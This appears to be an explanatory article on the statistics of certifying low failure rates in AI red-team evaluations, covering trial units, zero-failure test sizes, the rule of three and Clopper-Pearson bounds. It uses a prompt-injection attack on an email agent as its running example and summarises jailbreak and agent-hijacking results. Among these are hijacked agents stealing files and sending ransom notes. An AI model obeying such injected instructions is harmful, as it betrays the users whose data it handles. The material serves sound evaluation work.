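# How many attack trials and held-out attack sets it takes to certify a low failure rate

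## What it means to certify a failure rate

In an adversarial evaluation, also called red teaming, people or programs deliberately attack an AI system and count how often it does something it should not. Red teams used to look mainly for examples of failure. A single prompt that drew a dangerous answer from a chatbot was a finding, and the developer tried to fix it. Many evaluations now produce a number, usually an attack success rate, which developers cite when they argue that a system is safe enough to release. Deciding exactly what to count is harder than getting from the count to a statement like "the failure rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence", which takes only old and fairly simple statistics.

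Suppose a company sells an AI agent that answers, files and forwards customers' email and makes appointments for them. Anyone can email a customer, so anyone can send the agent text that poses as an instruction. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical post from NIST, the US standards institute, calls this kind of attack agent hijacking. It works because the agent receives its developer's instructions and untrusted data in one input, with no clear line between them. The company wants to claim that fewer than 1% of injection attempts against its agent succeed.

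### From a count to a rate

A trial is one scored attack attempt, or one whole series of attempts if the claim counts series. A failure is a trial in which the attack succeeds, meaning the system does what it should not. In NIST's tests, for example, the agent gets a legitimate task from a user, encounters an attack in the data, and fails if it completes the attacker's task. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated attack distribution ends in failure. The attack distribution consists of the source of the attacks and a repeatable rule for drawing from it.

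To see why that last condition matters, suppose the company's red team writes 200 injection emails and the agent resists every one. This result is evidence about a failure rate only if the 200 emails came from some larger population, and nobody can sample again from whatever five colleagues thought of in March. The company could instead generate emails by a rule: pick one of eight attack methods at equal odds, pick one of fifty malicious goals at equal odds, let a fixed program write the email, and put it in a randomly chosen mailbox. Because the company could run that rule again tomorrow and get 200 different emails of the same kind, "the failure rate on emails of this kind" has a clear meaning.

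NIST AI 800-3, a 2026 document on the statistics of AI evaluations, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ, and they need different calculations. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators of attacks to write down a probabilistic threat model that specifies the criterion for a successful attack, a probability distribution over the attacker's goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works, such as resources and access to the model. An attack success rate is then an estimate of a probability defined by that threat model. They accept that much red teaming doesn't try to estimate a probability and serves as an existence proof. Such red teaming can prove that a system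 can fail, but it cannot prove that the system is unable to fail, however many attacks are unsuccessful.

Even with a proper attack distribution, a report that no attack succeeded is incomplete without the number of trials. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, 50 independent trials will all pass with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so even an agent that misses the target would be expected to pass them all. More trials can rule out lower failure rates, but only down to a limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this limit with AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. Zero failures in 520 trials is good evidence that the rate is below 0.57%, but hardly any evidence that it is below 0.1%, because a system with a failure rate of 0.1% would still pass all 520 trials 59% of the time.

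The figure of 0.57% is an upper bound, the largest failure rate still compatible with the results at the chosen confidence level. The confidence level describes the method that produces the bound. If the company repeated its whole evaluation many times with fresh attacks, the bound would vary, and at a confidence level of 95%, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true failure rate. The remaining 5% is the permitted error, which statisticians write as δ. An evaluator certifies a target rate (1% for the email agent) by obtaining an upper bound at or below it, using a procedure fixed in advance. A system can be certified even if some attacks work every time, as long as the attack distribution rarely produces them.

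### What counts as one trial

The company has to choose which unit to count before it can do any of this arithmetic. Suppose its team starts with 40 original attack emails, called seeds, and writes five versions of each. It runs the agent ten times on every version, because language models pick their words partly at random and the same email can lead to different behaviour. Of the 2,000 responses, twelve are failures, and all twelve come from three versions of one seed.

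| Unit | Trials | Failures | Observed rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% | one email, processed once |
| Prompt | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | one email text, with ten chances to work |
| Seed | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | one attack idea, with five wordings and ten chances each |

All three rates are correct, but only one is below 1%. A company that chooses the unit after reading the log can largely choose its result.

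The gaps in real data are often much wider than in this example. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit of Qualcomm (2026) describe attack prompts that had already broken their target model but then worked in only 5 of 10 further tries, so a verdict on a single response to such a prompt is close to a coin toss. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking result for Llama 2, an older open model, using 50 harmful requests and no attack technique. In the baseline run, none of the requests succeeded. When the researchers made each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, their stricter automated judge found at least one successful response for half of the requests. Some of the responses were incoherent, so the exact figure depends on how far one trusts the judge. Still, the baseline of 0 out of 50 was clearly a poor guide to what a patient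 attacker would get.

Published success rates mix these units. In one comparison analyzed by Chouldechova and colleagues, a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% and an older method, GCG, scored 31%. The evaluators sampled 392 responses per harmful request for Generation Exploitation, but only one for GCG. They counted a Generation Exploitation request as broken if its highest-scoring response passed the judge. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so these two numbers don't show which method is better.

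The rule for combining responses is therefore part of the definition of the unit. "At least one of ten" is the natural rule for a safety claim, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. Monteuuis and colleagues propose the opposite rule for attack research, counting a prompt as a successful attack only if all k repeated evaluations are harmful. That rule is sensible for someone who wants reliable attacks, but it would be badly misleading in a safety claim. If a prompt has a 50% chance of producing a harmful response on each of ten independent runs, the chance of at least one harmful response is 99.9%, while the chance that all ten are harmful is about 0.1%.

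One also cannot convert a failure rate from one unit to another afterwards without the full log. Chouldechova and colleagues ran Llama 2 under 49 sampling settings. The average success rate per response stayed near 20% in nearly all of them, while the share of requests broken at least once in 49 samples rose with the randomness of the sampling. More randomness gave a small chance of success to many requests that had practically none, which hardly changes the average but greatly raises the chance of at least one success in 49 tries.

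The email agent company's claim is about injection attempts, so a trial is one attack email, newly drawn from the attack distribution and processed once. If the company would rather make a claim about attack ideas, a trial is one seed, and the sample size is 40.

Skilled human attackers do not fit any row of the table, because an expert adjusts each probe after reading the reply to the last. Kaur insists that an expert who sends a hundred such probes has run one trial, since the probes are neither independent nor alike. The unit to count is the campaign, which is the whole sequence in which the attacker learns from each result. A second trial requires starting over with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first. Kaur considers miscounting probes the most likely way for an evaluator to make a system look safer than it is with this kind of statistics, and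 the error can be large. If ten experts each send the email agent a hundred probes and none succeeds, counting the probes as 1,000 independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence, while counting them as ten campaigns gives 26%.

Large public competitions need the same care. NIST helped analyse one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. That is about 600 attempts per person, many of them presumably small revisions of the one before. The competition is a rich source of attacks, but a confidence bound should not use 250,000 as n, because such revisions are not independent trials.

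Ten expert campaigns bound a failure rate poorly, but even one can be strong evidence about whether a system is acceptable. Kaur illustrates this with made-up rates. If a team breaks unsafe systems in 90% of its campaigns and acceptable ones in 10%, a single unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If unsafe systems fail on one prompt in a thousand and acceptable ones on half as many, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much. To use this argument, someone must measure the team's success rate on a system known to be breakable, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports such a figure.

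### The Claude 2 model card

A 2023 disclosure shows how easily the unit gets lost. Anthropic released its chatbot model Claude 2 that July with a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits. The card reported a test on 328 held-out harmful prompts, in which the model gave a response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* also reported the result as four cases out of 328.

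Counted by prompt, the observed failure rate is 4 in 328, or 1.2%, and Kaur computes an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. If the prompts are accepted as independent draws from a relevant population, the data support a claim that the failure rate per prompt was below about 3.1%, but not that it was below 1%.

But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the scoring covered 1,640 responses, while the count of four referred to prompts. It is a mistake to divide 4 by 1,640 and report a rate of 0.24%, because the numerator counts prompts and the denominator counts responses. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted as a case whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the total is between 4 and 20, and the observed rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card adds only that about half of the sampled responses were bad in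 one of the four cases, which isn't enough to calculate the exact rate.

Kaur holds that a deployment claim needs the missing per-response rate, because responses are what users receive. This seems right for ordinary users, but the rate per prompt is arguably more relevant for an attacker who can press "regenerate" four times. The card should have reported both, and Anthropic already had the data to do so. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude 2*, was vaguer still. It described an internal test on a "large representative set of harmful prompts", with automated scoring and regular manual checks, and said Claude 2 was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. It did not say whether that ratio compared rates per prompt or per response, or what population the prompts represented.

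### Choosing the target from exposure

So far the 1% has been an arbitrary round number. The company can do better by asking how often attackers will get to try. An attempt comes to nothing with probability 1 − p, so N independent attempts all come to nothing with probability (1 − p)^N, and the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
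|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

At the company's target failure rate of 1%, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after 69 emails and is almost certain to after a thousand, which would cost next to nothing to send.

The formula can also be solved for the failure rate. If q is the largest acceptable chance of any success in N attempts, the failure rate has to stay below 1 − (1 − q)^(1/N). For q = 5% and N = 1,000, this limit is about 5.1 in 100,000, or one in 19,500 attempts, which is nearly 200 times stricter than 1%. For q = 5% and small failure rates, the limit is approximately 0.051/N.

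A target of 1% per attempt still suits a system that gives the attacker very few attempts. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 4.9%. The company can keep the overall risk at that level if it can reliably cut off a sender after five suspicious emails and stop the same person from coming back under another address, though it is far from certain that it can. Lowering N is often easier than lowering p. Both have to be in the same unit, so a failure rate per campaign goes with a number of campaigns.

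The formula can be far off because real attempts are not independent. NIST measured an average success rate of 57% across five malicious tasks with one attempt at each, and 80% with 25 attempts at each. With p = 57%, the formula would give almost 100% after 25 attempts. Repetition helps little on a task that the agent almost never carries out.

For a large deployment, the expected number of failures may be a better guide than the chance of at least one. The expected number is N times p, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the company's customers together receive 200,000 injection emails a month, a failure rate of 1% means an average of 2,000 hijacked agents a month. A company that could tolerate 20 a month needs a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

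What the hijacked agent does also matters. NIST's five tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. If the harmless task makes up much of the mix and there is a single target for the average failure rate, whether the agent passes would depend mostly on that task. Setting a separate target for each type of harm avoids this but requires more trials.

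### Choosing the confidence level

The company may certify an agent whose true failure rate is above the target, which harms customers whose mail leaks and the people who wrote to them. It may also fail to certify an agent that is good enough, which leaves the company with delays and further testing. The confidence level limits only the risk of a false certificate. The company normally chooses that level, so outsiders have good reason to ask why it chose the one it did.

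The chance that a certified claim is true depends on how many of the tested agents fail too often, so it can be well below 95% even when the test has 95% confidence. Suppose 1,000 agents take a test that an agent with a failure rate just above 1% has a 5% chance of passing. If 500 of them are bad agents with that failure rate and the other 500 hardly ever fail, about 25 bad agents and 500 good ones pass, and roughly one certificate in twenty is wrong. If 950 are bad and 50 are good, about 47 bad agents and 50 good ones pass, and nearly half of the certificates are wrong.

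Kaur's method for setting the standard of evidence takes this into account. It uses the prior odds that the system is unsafe and an estimate of how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay release unnecessarily. With even odds and a release error 100 times as bad as a delay, the test result must be at least 100 times more probable for an acceptable system than for an unsafe one to justify release. This is stricter than 99% confidence, which only requires that a system that misses the target have at most a 1% chance of so good a result. If an acceptable system fails at half the unsafe rate, Kaur's standard requires about twice as many clean trials as 99% confidence does. Few companies could defend exact values for these inputs, but even rough ones show whether 95% confidence is anywhere near enough.

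A confidence level of 90% is reasonable for internal decisions that the company can easily reverse, such as whether a new version of the agent may go on to more expensive testing. Published claims usually use 95%, mostly by convention. That level seems acceptable where something else limits the damage, for instance if the agent has to ask the user before it sends anything to a new address. When one failure does lasting harm to people who never agreed to the risk, 99% is easier to defend.

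The company has to choose the confidence level before the test. Zero failures in 520 trials gives an upper bound of 0.44% at 90% confidence, 0.57% at 95% and 0.88% at 99%, and a team that has already seen its result will find reasons to choose the level that suits it. Raising the confidence level also takes fewer extra trials than lowering the target failure rate. With no failures, going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more trials, while going from a target of 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many.

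## Setting the number of independent trials before the test

Once the company has chosen a target failure rate and a confidence level, it can calculate how many trials it needs. In the simplest plan, the company draws n attack emails from its attack distribution, runs the agent once on each, and certifies the target only if no attack succeeds. The calculation assumes independent trials, so the company needs more trials if the attacks resemble one another.

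### The zero-failure test

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is exactly 1%, so that it only just misses the target. It gets through one trial with probability 0.99 and through n independent trials with probability 0.99^n, or in general (1 − p)^n. A worse agent has a smaller chance of getting through, so among all the agents that deserve to fail the test, the one at exactly 1% is the most likely to slip past. The company needs that chance to be no larger than the permitted error:

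(1 − p)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For a target of 1% at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.07, so the company needs 299 clean trials. With 298, an agent at 1% would slip past 5.004% of the time, which is just too often. The same formula gives the number of clean trials for other targets and confidence levels:

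| Target failure rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is roughly ln(1/δ) / p. Because n grows in proportion to 1/p but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, a stricter target adds many more trials than higher confidence does. At a target of 1%, every additional 230 clean trials cut the chance of passing a bad agent by a factor of about ten, so going from 90% to 99.9% confidence only triples the number of trials.

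The same calculation applies outside AI. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the same 299 and 459 for measuring radioactivity. With 299 random measurements, one can be 95% confident that the largest is above the 99th percentile of the whole site. Each measurement has a 1% chance of landing in the top 1%, so the chance that all 299 miss it is again 0.99²⁹⁹.

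A test can also have too few trials for any result to pass. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army Research Laboratory report on reliability testing, gives the example of using 100 trials to show with 99% confidence that a failure rate is at most 3%. A system that fails exactly 3% of the time would get through all 100 trials without a failure 4.8% of the time. That is above the 1% allowed at 99% confidence, so even a perfect score doesn't meet the standard. The smallest test that can meet it has 152 trials.

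The two percentages in a claim are also easy to swap. Collins describes an imaginary client who wants to assert 95% reliability with 90% confidence, which takes 45 runs with no failures or 77 with one. Collins tells the client 29 and 46, which are the numbers for 90% reliability with 95% confidence. The 29 also appears in the first row of the table.

### The rule of three

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, or about 3. A target of p therefore needs about 3/p clean trials, and n clean trials give an upper bound of about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, made this "rule of three" well known among doctors, though Louis had published on the same problem two years earlier. The rule is slightly conservative because its bound is a little higher than the exact one-sided bound. Even at n = 20, it gives 15%, against an exact value of 13.9%.

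*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. A series of 25 operations without such an injury would give the 12% bound.

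An example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand shows why the sample size should be set before the test. An established contrast agent for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. Showing that the new agent is safer would have taken 1,996 patients without a reaction, a number that could have been calculated before the first patient was treated.

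Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, set their limit in advance. They tested a method for finding faults in a simulated decision system, and required the upper bound on its false-report rate to be at most 20%. The method reported a stable fault in none of 20 healthy components, which gave a bound of 13.9%, so it passed. One false report would have raised the bound to about 22%, so this was in effect a zero-failure test.

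The rule of three bounds the attack success rate, but not the number of successes in the next batch. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise people who have used it to set a limit of three on the number of events in a future series. An email agent with 299 clean trials could still have a true rate of 0.997%, the highest that this result allows at 95% confidence. If it does, the probability that more than three of the next 299 attacks succeed is about 35%.

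A more basic objection is that the rule of three ignores everything known before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, returned to the contrast agent and assumed beforehand that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, that upper limit fell to 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule. This approach is reasonable for a doctor choosing between the two agents. It is less suitable for a certificate, because much of the difference comes from the prior, and a company that sells an email agent will have a more optimistic prior than its customers.

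Their warning against treating the bound as a best guess is harder to dismiss. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound of 3 in 13,000 as the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using their best estimate of the rate gives 5.3%, so the cautious 	figure made the danger look about a third as large. The email company could make the same mistake by taking an upper bound of 1% as the old agent's failure rate and announcing that a new version with a measured rate of 0.5% is twice as safe, when the old version may never have failed at all.

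### A good agent can fail the test

The zero-failure test protects customers from bad agents but often rejects good ones. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the target, gets through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it passes 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, the agent must fail no more than about once in 5,800 attempts, a rate nearly sixty times lower than the 1% the company wants to claim.

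A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the agent misses the target. One failure in 299 trials gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the failure rate, so the company cannot claim 1%, but the observed rate is only 0.33%. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, separates test results from deployment decisions and forbids treating an unresolved claim as safe. It would be just as wrong to treat the company's unresolved 1% claim as proof that the agent is dangerous.

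The low pass rate also weakens the evidence from a pass. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate passes 22% of the time and an agent with a 1% failure rate passes 5% of the time, so a pass is 4.5 times as likely from the better agent. Requiring a longer clean run makes the evidence stronger but the pass rarer. Kaur calculates that 915 clean trials would favour 0.5% over 1% by a factor of 100, but an agent at 0.5%, which the test is meant to clear, would produce a run like that only 1% of the time.

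### Allowing some failures

The way out is to run more trials and tolerate a few failures. If the plan allows up to c failures, the chance that an agent at the target rate passes is the sum of its chances of having 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c failures:

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), for k from 0 to c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. The company needs the smallest n for which this sum is at most δ. With one failure allowed, the answer for 1% at 95% confidence is 473 trials. An agent at 1% has no failures in 473 trials with probability 0.86% and exactly one with probability 4.12%, which makes 4.98% in total. No neat formula gives n directly, but a computer can raise n until the condition holds.

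All four plans below certify a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The last three columns give the chance that an agent with the stated true failure rate passes.

| Failures allowed | Trials | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.2% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% | 99% |

Allowing one failure requires 174 more trials, allowing a second adds another 155, and allowing a third adds another 145. A bad agent still passes at most 5% of the time under every plan. The observed rate has to stay well below the target. Three failures in 773 trials is 0.39%, and a company that observes 0.9% in a test of this size falls far short of certifying 1%.

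### Choosing the trials and the allowed failures together

To pick a plan, the company needs the target and the confidence level, an estimate of the agent's true failure rate, perhaps from trials during development, and the chance of passing it wants if that estimate is correct. Starting with zero allowed failures, it finds the smallest number of trials, n, that meets the confidence level, then calculates the chance of passing at the estimated rate. If that chance is too low, it allows one more failure and recalculates both n and the chance of passing, repeating until the chance is high enough.

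Suppose the company wants at least a 90% chance of passing. If it believes the failure rate is 0.1%, 473 trials with one allowed failure are enough. At 0.2%, it needs 773 trials with three allowed failures. At 0.5%, even an 80% chance takes 1,941 trials with 12 allowed failures, which gives 82%. That is six and a half times as many trials as the zero-failure test, but a pass is also stronger evidence of a low rate, since it is about 16 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%.

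The number of trials needed rises steeply as the agent's true failure rate approaches the target. At a true rate of 0.9%, an 80% chance of passing would take roughly 59,000 trials, and the company would do better to improve the agent or claim 2% instead. The team has usually fixed the attacks it knows about, so the failure rate on new attacks is likely to be higher than the rate it saw during development, and it makes sense to plan for a few more failures than expected.

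The company must choose the plan before the test begins. If it runs 299 trials, sees one failure and then adds 174 more to try to meet the 473-trial plan, an agent with a 1% failure rate has two chances to pass, and its total probability of passing exceeds 5%. Each additional version or type of harm with its own target also needs its own plan.

### The persistent attacker

If an attacker sends a thousand emails and the attempts are independent, the failure rate must be below about 5.1 in 100,000 to keep the chance of any success to 5%. By the zero-failure formula, certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes 58,404 trials without a failure, about 195 times as many as certifying a 1% failure rate. If each trial costs ten cents to run and score, the total cost rises from $30 to about $5,800. That is affordable for attacks that a program writes, but impractical for attacks that experts write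 by hand.

Even then, a good agent may not pass. One that fails once in 100,000 attempts, five times better than necessary, has only a 56% chance of completing 58,404 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure raises its chance of passing to 76% but requires about 92,500 trials.

The company could instead treat a whole sequence of 1,000 emails from one attacker as one trial, count it as a failure if any email succeeds, and set the target failure rate at 5% per sequence. That takes 59 clean sequences, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The total of 59,000 emails is almost the same as before, but the assumption is weaker because only the sequences have to be independent of one another. The emails within a sequence can be related in any way.

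If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, the whole sequence of attempts has to count as one trial, as with expert campaigns. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, adds that each sequence should have its own fixed budget.

A log that already contains successes allows a different calculation. *Cortex* estimates the chance of at least one success in k fresh attempts from how often a random selection of k recorded attempts would include a success. If one attack email worked in 2 of 50 independent runs, the estimate for ten runs is 36%. If the email never worked, the estimate is zero for every k, even if there were only a few runs. This method gives no upper bound, so it cannot replace the 58,404 clean trials.

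### Public benchmarks against the table

Most developers test on a public set of prompts whose size someone else chose. The three sets below consist of harmful requests, so they would not work for tests with injection emails, but their sizes are typical. The figures assume the prompts are independent draws and use 95% confidence.

| Set | Prompts | Upper bound if no prompt succeeds | Failures allowed for a 1% claim | Chance of a clean run at a true rate of 0.1% |
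|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 0 | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 0 | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 1 | 59% |

All three are large enough to certify a 1% failure rate, StrongREJECT only barely, but all fall far short of the 2,995 clean trials needed for 0.1%. Seven of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% claim. The exception is XSTest, whose 250 harmless prompts measure whether a model refuses too much, so it could not support a claim about attacks anyway. The largest is SafetyBench, which has 2,100 questions in the version Kaur counted, but they are multiple-choice questions about safety rather than attacks.

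Running AdvBench six times would produce 3,120 results, but it would not certify a 0.1% failure rate, because the 520 prompts would be the same each time. To certify that rate, a developer needs a source that can keep producing new attacks.

The arithmetic supports Kaur's conclusion that such benchmarks are adequate for common failures and far too small for rare ones, but "adequate" is a little generous in practice. On HarmBench, a single successful attack among 400 prompts means the model can't be certified below a 1% failure rate, and a model with a true rate of 0.5% would have at least one 87% of the time.

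### Comparing two systems

Companies often want to claim that a new version of an agent is safer than the old one, which is different from claiming that either version's failure rate is below some limit. Suppose the old version fails 1% of the time and the new one 0.5%. With 299 trials each, we would expect about three failures from the old version and one or two from the new one. In about a third of such tests, the new version would fail at least as many times as the old one.

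The usual approximation for the number of trials per system is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here z₁ is 1.645 if the company accepts a 5% chance of announcing an improvement when there is none, and z₂ is 0.842 if it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the result is 3,679 trials for each system, as Kaur also finds. A test that looks for a change in either direction needs about 4,670. Kaur puts the chance of detecting this improvement at 23% with a test the size of AdvBench and 19% with one the size of HarmBench.

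In 3,679 trials each, the old agent fails about 37 times and the new one about 18. The difference has a standard deviation of 7.4 from chance alone, so it is about two and a half standard deviations above zero, which is just enough to detect it 80% of the time.

Comparing 3,679 trials with 299 would be unfair, because the 299-trial test passes an agent with a 0.5% failure rate only 22% of the time. A test that passes such an agent about 80% of the time needs 1,941 trials, while the two-system comparison needs 7,358 in total, nearly four times as many. Testing two systems instead of one doubles the total, and replacing a fixed target with a second noisy count roughly doubles the trials each system needs. Using the same attacks on both systems can reduce the number if the systems tend to fail on the same ones.

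The size of the improvement matters even more than the number of systems. By the same formula, detecting an improvement from 1% to 0.1% takes about 830 trials per system, although the approximation is rough with so few failures. Detecting an improvement from 1% to 0.8% takes about 27,600. Anthropic announced that Claude 2 was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. If Claude 2's true rate of harmful responses was 1.2% per prompt and Claude 1.3's was 2.4%, a test would have needed about 1,500 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

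## Computing the upper bound and checking its coverage

Suppose the company runs a planned test of 1,000 attack emails and three succeed. The observed failure rate is 0.3%, but the true rate could be higher, and the upper bound has to reflect by how much. Several formulas exist for this bound, and at 95% confidence their results range from 0.58% to 0.77%. If none of the 1,000 emails had succeeded, the results would range from zero to 0.30%.

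Such a formula should be judged by its coverage, the actual probability that the bound lies at or above the true failure rate. The confidence level printed beside a bound, called the nominal level, is the coverage the formula is designed to achieve. Actual coverage can differ from it, depending on the number of trials and the true rate. Coverage also changes in jumps as the true rate changes. Failures come in whole numbers, so a test of fixed size can produce only a few different bounds near zero, and coverage drops each time the true rate rises past one of them.

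### The normal approximation

The textbook formula rests on the central limit theorem, by which the observed rate over many independent trials varies around the true rate roughly in a bell curve. With k failures in n trials, the upper bound at 95% confidence is

k/n + 1.645 × √[(k/n)(1 − k/n)/n],

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds 5% of the time. Three failures in 1,000 trials give 0.3% + 0.28%, or 0.58%. This is too low. An agent with a true rate of 0.58% would have three or fewer failures about 16% of the time, so the result can't rule that rate out at 95% confidence.

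After a run with no failures, the square root is zero, which makes the bound zero. A single harmless email would then be enough to certify any target. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 0.1%. It will get through 1,000 trials without a failure 37% of the time, and the bound of zero is then below the true rate. Any run with at least one failure gives a bound of 0.26% or more, which is above the true rate. The coverage is therefore 63%, although the nominal level is 95%.

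The error also makes the test easier to pass. In a test of 299 trials, one failure gives a normal bound of 0.88%, so a company using this formula could claim a failure rate below 1% with zero or one failures. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass that test 20% of the time instead of 5%.

More trials don't reliably improve coverage. In their classic study, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the coverage of the two-sided version, which also has a lower limit and uses 1.96 instead of 1.645. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. At 592 trials, the upper limit after one failure falls just below 0.5%, so the interval now misses the true rate in every run with exactly one failure, about 15% of all runs. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials and drops to 85.2% at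 954.

Textbooks commonly allow the formula when the expected numbers of failures and successes are both at least 5, or at least 10 in stricter books. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still be as low as 87.5% under the first rule and 92.6% under the second, however large the sample. Checking either rule also requires knowing the true failure rate. If the email agent fails 0.1% of the time, it would take 5,000 trials to reach five expected failures.

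### The same formula in language-model evaluations

The normal approximation is also the usual source of error bars in evaluations of language models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it by simulation, drawing 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1 and generating 200 test results for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the recorded results, also fell short of 95%. It can't give a useful upper bound when a test records no failures, because resampling those results never produces a failure.

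The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over all possible rates, and only about one in a hundred of the simulated rates would be below 1%. Coverage can be much lower when failures are rare. With 100 trials and a true failure rate of exactly 1%, the same interval covers the true rate about 63% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations at fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, but the lowest failure rate among these is 5%, well above the rates that safety claims are normally about.

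They accept the normal approximation for evaluations with thousands of questions but don't name an exact threshold. This is too lenient for rare failures, because the approximation's accuracy depends much more on the expected number of failures than on the number of trials. With one expected failure, coverage is about 63% at 100, 1,000 or 5,000 trials.

### Inverting the binomial

The Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934, avoids the bell curve and uses the binomial distribution directly. It takes the same sum as a test plan that allows some failures, the probability of k or fewer failures in n trials, but solves it for p instead of n. The probability falls as the candidate rate p rises, and the upper bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to exactly δ:

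Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j) = δ, for j from 0 to k.

Statisticians call this inverting the binomial, because it works back from the count to the rate. Any rate above the bound would make k or fewer failures less likely than the permitted error. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the zero-failure formula.

A computer can solve the equation by trial and error, but there is a shortcut. Imagine that each trial draws a random number between 0 and 1, and that the attack succeeds if the number is below p. There are k or fewer failures exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest of the n numbers is at least p. The (k + 1)th smallest of n such numbers follows a known distribution, the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The upper bound is therefore the point that this distribution stays below with probability 1 − δ:

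upper bound = the 1 − δ quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

For three failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound is the 95% quantile of Beta(4, 997), which is 0.77%. A spreadsheet can compute it with BETA.INV(0.95, 4, 997). The bound is 0.30% for no failures, 0.47% for one, 0.63% for two, 0.91% for four and 1.05% for five, so with 1,000 trials the company can certify a failure rate below 1% if it sees at most four failures.

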